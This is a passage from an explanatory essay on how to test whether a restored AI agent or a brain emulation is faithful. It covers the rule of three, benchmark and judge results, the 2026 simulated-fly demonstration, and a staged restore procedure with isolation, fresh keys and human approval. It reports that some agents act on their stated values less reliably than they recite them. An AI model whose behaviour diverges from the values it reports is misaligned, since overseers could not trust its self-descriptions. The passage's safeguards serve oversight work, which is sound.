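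The original person's test scores also vary from day to day. Suppose her score on a memory test has a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two of her scores then has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7 points, so 95% of such differences are within about 14 points. A copy whose average score had dropped by 10 points would still fall within that range about 70% of the time. Testing the original eight times before the scan and the copy eight times afterwards, then comparing the averages, would narrow the range to about 5 points. With a hundred different tests, about five would fall outside their 95% ranges by chance even if the copy were perfect.

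PAI-Bench is a battery of 32 tests for AI agents. It covers whether an agent remembers its identity, acts on its values, resists false claims about itself and accepts authorised changes. Two of the models were noticeably worse at acting on their identities than at recalling them. On the first set of identities, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 76% for recall and 56% for behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 71% and 57%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78% and 80%. How well an agent recites its values therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will act on them.

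The scores depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 graded the same 768 answers, they gave the same grade to only 48%, and Claude's average was 12.5 percentage points lower. An operator who used one judge before a backup and another after the restore could mistake a difference between the judges for damage to the agent. Zhao and Zhao have not yet tested the same agent before and after a move, which is the comparison an operator would need. They also state that the benchmark doesn't authenticate an agent or show that it is conscious.

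Human experts could act as judges instead. Terasem, a movement that the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt helped to found, has proposed that psychologists interview software built from a person's recorded conversations and other data, then compare it with the person shown in the records. Because the psychologists and the software would rely on much the same records, the psychologists could judge whether the software was a good likeness but could not check memories that the person never recorded.

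Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap separates the different things that success in emulation could mean. The levels below are theirs, and the right-hand column gives the kind of evidence that each would seem to need:

| Level of success | What it requires | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parts list and complete scan | An inventory of the brain's components, and a detailed scan of one brain | Checks against the tissue |
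| 2. Brain database | A map that combines the two | Checks of traced neurons and synapses |
| 3. Functional emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as the patterns of sleep and waking | Recordings from other brains |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of normal behaviour and learning | Broad tests of ability |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's | Recordings and tests of the same individual |
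| 6a. Social role | Other people accept the emulation in a role, such as a job | Performance in the role |
| 6b. Mind | The same kinds of conscious experience as the original brain would have had | No agreed test |
| 6c. Personal identity | The emulation continues the original person | No agreed test |

An emulation could succeed in a person's job and still fail as an emulation of that particular person. For example, a woman's employer might be satisfied with a copy that her husband would hardly recognise.

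### How many clean trials are enough

Even a good test can miss a rare fault. Suppose a restored agent does something badly wrong on a proportion p of its tasks. The chance that n independent tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

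| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The operator therefore needs about 30,000 fault-free trials to rule out a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks. If one trial fails, the operator needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. The first row applies to the five successful round trips in Zhao and Zhao's migration study. A method that fails 40% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about 8% of the time.

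The trials also have to be independent and resemble the agent's real work. Asking the same question 30,000 times is closer to one trial than to 30,000. A fault may depend on an unusual event, such as a supplier asking for a refund in a foreign currency. An operator who suspects this can test such refunds directly, and may find in one attempt a fault that random tasks would have taken years to reveal.

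An operator can test an AI agent many times by starting hundreds of copies from the same backup, giving each one different tasks, and deleting them afterwards. Doing this to an emulated person would be much harder to justify, since each copy might be conscious and want to go on living. Testing a single copy over many years avoids that problem, but she would learn and change during that time, so the later results would be weaker evidence about the restore.

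How often one copy fails is also different from how often the procedure produces a faulty copy. Someone deciding whether to have her brain scanned wants to know the second rate, which even thirty thousand tests of one emulation wouldn't measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one restore in a hundred goes wrong, technicians would need to test about 300 restored people and find no failures.

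### The fly demonstration of 2026

In early March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly, and the video drew millions of views.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system behind the video. The team used an existing model of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons wired together according to a connectome, and an existing model of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passed signals from the simulated senses to the brain model and a few commands from the brain model to the body. For example, activity in certain neurons meant "turn", and activity in another meant "go forward". Separate controllers, which earlier researchers had trained to imitate real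 flies' movements, then converted these commands into leg movements.

The walking could therefore look realistic even if the brain model was badly wrong. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* compares the effect to a puppet. The Foundation is a non-profit that promotes research on brain emulation, and Linssen and Koene work for it. It argues that such a body could make the output of a random number generator look like fly behaviour. It also points out that the surroundings were so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

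*The digital sphinx* illustrates this objection. Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington connected a simulated fly's body to the connectome of a roundworm, a legless animal with 302 neurons. They used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to adjust an artificial network between the worm's neurons and the fly's muscles, and the simulated fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes another neuroscientist, Srinivas Turaga, who thinks any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might have produced a walking fly.

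Brunton's experiment doesn't rule out that the wiring in Eon's model contributed to the fly's behavior. The two teams connected brain and body differently, and earlier work with the same fly brain model, without a body, had linked the taste of sugar to feeding and touch on the antennae to grooming. The wiring may well have helped determine when the fly stopped to clean itself, although it did not produce the movements. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* raised a similar point about the worm. Worms crawl rhythmically, so the training might have made use of a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. The reviewers asked the team to repeat the experiment with a random network and with the worm's connections shuffled, which would help settle the question.

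Eon acknowledges most of these limits in its account. It calls some of the model's visual activity "decorative" because that activity hardly affected what the fly did, and it warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and leads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that the result was not a full copy of a fly. Kenneth Hayworth, who had checked the preserved pig brain, was a private adviser to Eon. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

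The control that the reviewers asked for is useful for any restored mind. The tester replaces the part under test with a scrambled or empty version and sees whether the result changes. To check whether an agent's restored memories are working, an operator should give the same tests to a fresh copy of the model without those memories. Any question that the fresh copy also gets right is not evidence that the restore worked. During the development of PAI-Bench, agents with no information about their identity scored 11%, against 94% for agents that had it repeated in front of them, so most of that early score depended on the identity. Zhao and Zhao have not yet measured the equivalent baseline for the final version.

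The Carboncopies Foundation would judge a fly emulation mainly by its internal activity. It wants the model's neurons to fire in the same patterns and rhythms as those of a living fly, including when the fly isn't doing anything in particular. It would also ask whether the model had the memories of one individual, because a model could reproduce fly behaviour perfectly and still be only a generic fly.

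### Tests with a known answer

Comparing internal activity requires a reliable record of the original's activity, which doesn't exist for most brains. In its newsletter *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the Carboncopies Foundation says that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even in animals with a few hundred neurons. To help with this, it is preparing a Brain Emulation Challenge, in which researchers try to rebuild artificial brains from simulated scans and recordings. The Foundation's programmers generate these brains and know every connection and rule in them, so the organisers can compare each reconstruction with the original.

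Testing a reconstruction method on an artificial brain lets testers trace a failure to its cause. If a reconstruction behaves wrongly, they can see whether it missed a synapse or gave a neuron the wrong threshold. But an artificial brain contains only what its programmers thought to include, so a method could pass every test and still fail on living tissue if real memories depend on a molecule the programmers left out.

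Small animals offer a more realistic test. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, recommends mapping the wiring and recording the brain activity of several individuals of the same species. Researchers could then predict each animal's activity from its wiring and compare the prediction with the recording.

The hardest of these tests is to read a memory from a dead brain. The Carboncopies Foundation and the Brain Preservation Foundation offer a $100,000 prize to the first team to decode a non-trivial memory, or some other learned function, from a static map of synapses. At the end of 2025 nobody had won the prize, though four teams had received $25,000 each for work towards it, and the organisers were still discussing what should count as non-trivial.

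A convincing attempt to read memories from preserved brains would need a blind comparison. Suppose scientists train 20 mice, each in one of two mazes chosen at random, preserve their brains, and give the wiring maps to a team that doesn't know which mouse learned which maze. A team that guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Success would show that the maps contained some trace of the training that the team could read. But the team would only be choosing between two possibilities for each mouse, which is far from recovering a mouse's memories, let alone a person's.

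AI agents have an advantage here too, because the operator can test the backup while the original is still running. That would be impossible for a person whose brain the scan had destroyed. The operator can start a copy in isolation, give it and the original the same tasks, and compare the results. This trial restore would also reveal that the backup had left out a file, which checking a hash can't do.

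### What no test reaches

Passing every test of memory, skill and character would not settle whether an emulation has any experiences. *Carboncopies Connect* raises the worry that a medical emulation might be a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. Such a being would say it was conscious, so an emulation's answers can't rule this out. Linssen and Koene set the question aside and assume for the sake of argument that emulation is possible.

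Functionalists think the worry is mistaken. They hold that a state is a pain or a memory because of its role in the whole system, including its causes and effects, regardless of what the system is made of. An emulation that reproduced all the relevant causes and effects would therefore have the same mental states.

Chalmers thinks zombies are conceivable, but in *Mind Uploading* he defends a similar conclusion about emulations. He again imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with circuits that do exactly the same job. She would go on saying that she saw a bright red apple, since everything that controls her speech would work as before. If the fully artificial brain had no experiences, hers must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. They might have vanished all at once when the surgeons replaced a single neuron, which seems arbitrary. Or they might have faded, so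 that at some stage she was thinking clearly, had only a faint experience of pink, and sincerely believed that it was bright red. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that her experience would not change.

The argument assumes that the circuits do everything relevant that neurons do, and that it is implausible for anyone to be so wrong about her own experience. John Searle, a leading critic of functionalism, objected that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. A functionalist can answer that a simulated addition does add the numbers, and that minds may be more like arithmetic than storms.

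If functionalism is true, tests of an emulation's internal workings become more important. Two systems can behave alike in every test but produce that behaviour in different ways. For example, the simulated fly's trained controllers and a real fly's nervous system both produce walking. Matching behaviour alone therefore wouldn't show that an emulation had the right organisation. Functionalists also disagree about how much internal detail has to match, so an emulation could satisfy one functionalist and not another.

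Numerical identity is even harder to check. Two copies started from one backup initially give the same results on every test, so no measurement can identify the original. Someone who holds a biological theory of identity and someone who believes identity can branch could agree about every scan, memory and test score but disagree about whether the person had survived. More data can settle whether a copy meets one theory's conditions for survival, but not which theory is correct.

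### Restoring the purchasing agent step by step

The operator of the purchasing agent can leave consciousness and identity undecided, since its immediate concern is whether the agent is safe to use. On Thursday it has Monday's complete backup, and the rest of the world has had three more days. A sensible procedure would have six steps:

1. **Check integrity.** The operator confirms that Wednesday's agent has really stopped, so that the restore doesn't create a fork. It then compares the backup with a hash kept elsewhere, and compares its contents with a list of the parts that the agent needs.

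2. **Start without authority.** The restored copy runs in isolation, with no working keys and no way to send payments or messages. The operator tells it that today is Thursday and that it has been restored from Monday's backup. The software that Zhao and Zhao built for moving agents has a further safeguard, since its normal start-up route won't activate a copy that is only partly loaded.

3. **Reconcile with outside records.** The bank's records show Tuesday's payment, and the approval service shows that the approval has been used. The supplier list shows that the signing key has changed. The partner's dishonesty is harder to recover, because the agent may have been the only one who knew. If Tuesday's messages still exist, the operator should have someone read them, and until then it should treat every partner with whom the agent dealt on Tuesday or Wednesday as unverified.

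4. **Test.** The operator repeats the questions and practice orders that it gave the agent before Monday's backup, with the same judge, and gives them to a fresh model without the agent's memories as a control. It also presents Tuesday's bill again. The agent should now find the payment in the records and refuse to pay twice.

5. **Issue new keys.** Only a copy that has passed the tests gets a signing key, which it generates with fresh random numbers. The operator tells suppliers to reject both Monday's key and Tuesday's.

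6. **Restore powers in stages.** At first the agent can only read records. Next it drafts orders for a person to approve, then places small orders by itself, and finally larger ones.

The rule of three can help set the limits in the last step. After 300 drafted orders without a serious mistake, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate of such mistakes is below about 1%. If the operator then lets the agent spend up to £100 at a time, and a mistake can lose no more than the value of the order, the average loss should be less than £1 per order. To raise the limit to £1,000 and keep the average loss below £1, the operator would need 3,000 drafted orders without a serious mistake.

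This calculation assumes that future orders will be like the ones already checked. The dishonest partner can choose what to propose, so any order that involves it should still need a person's approval, however good the agent's record with everyone else.
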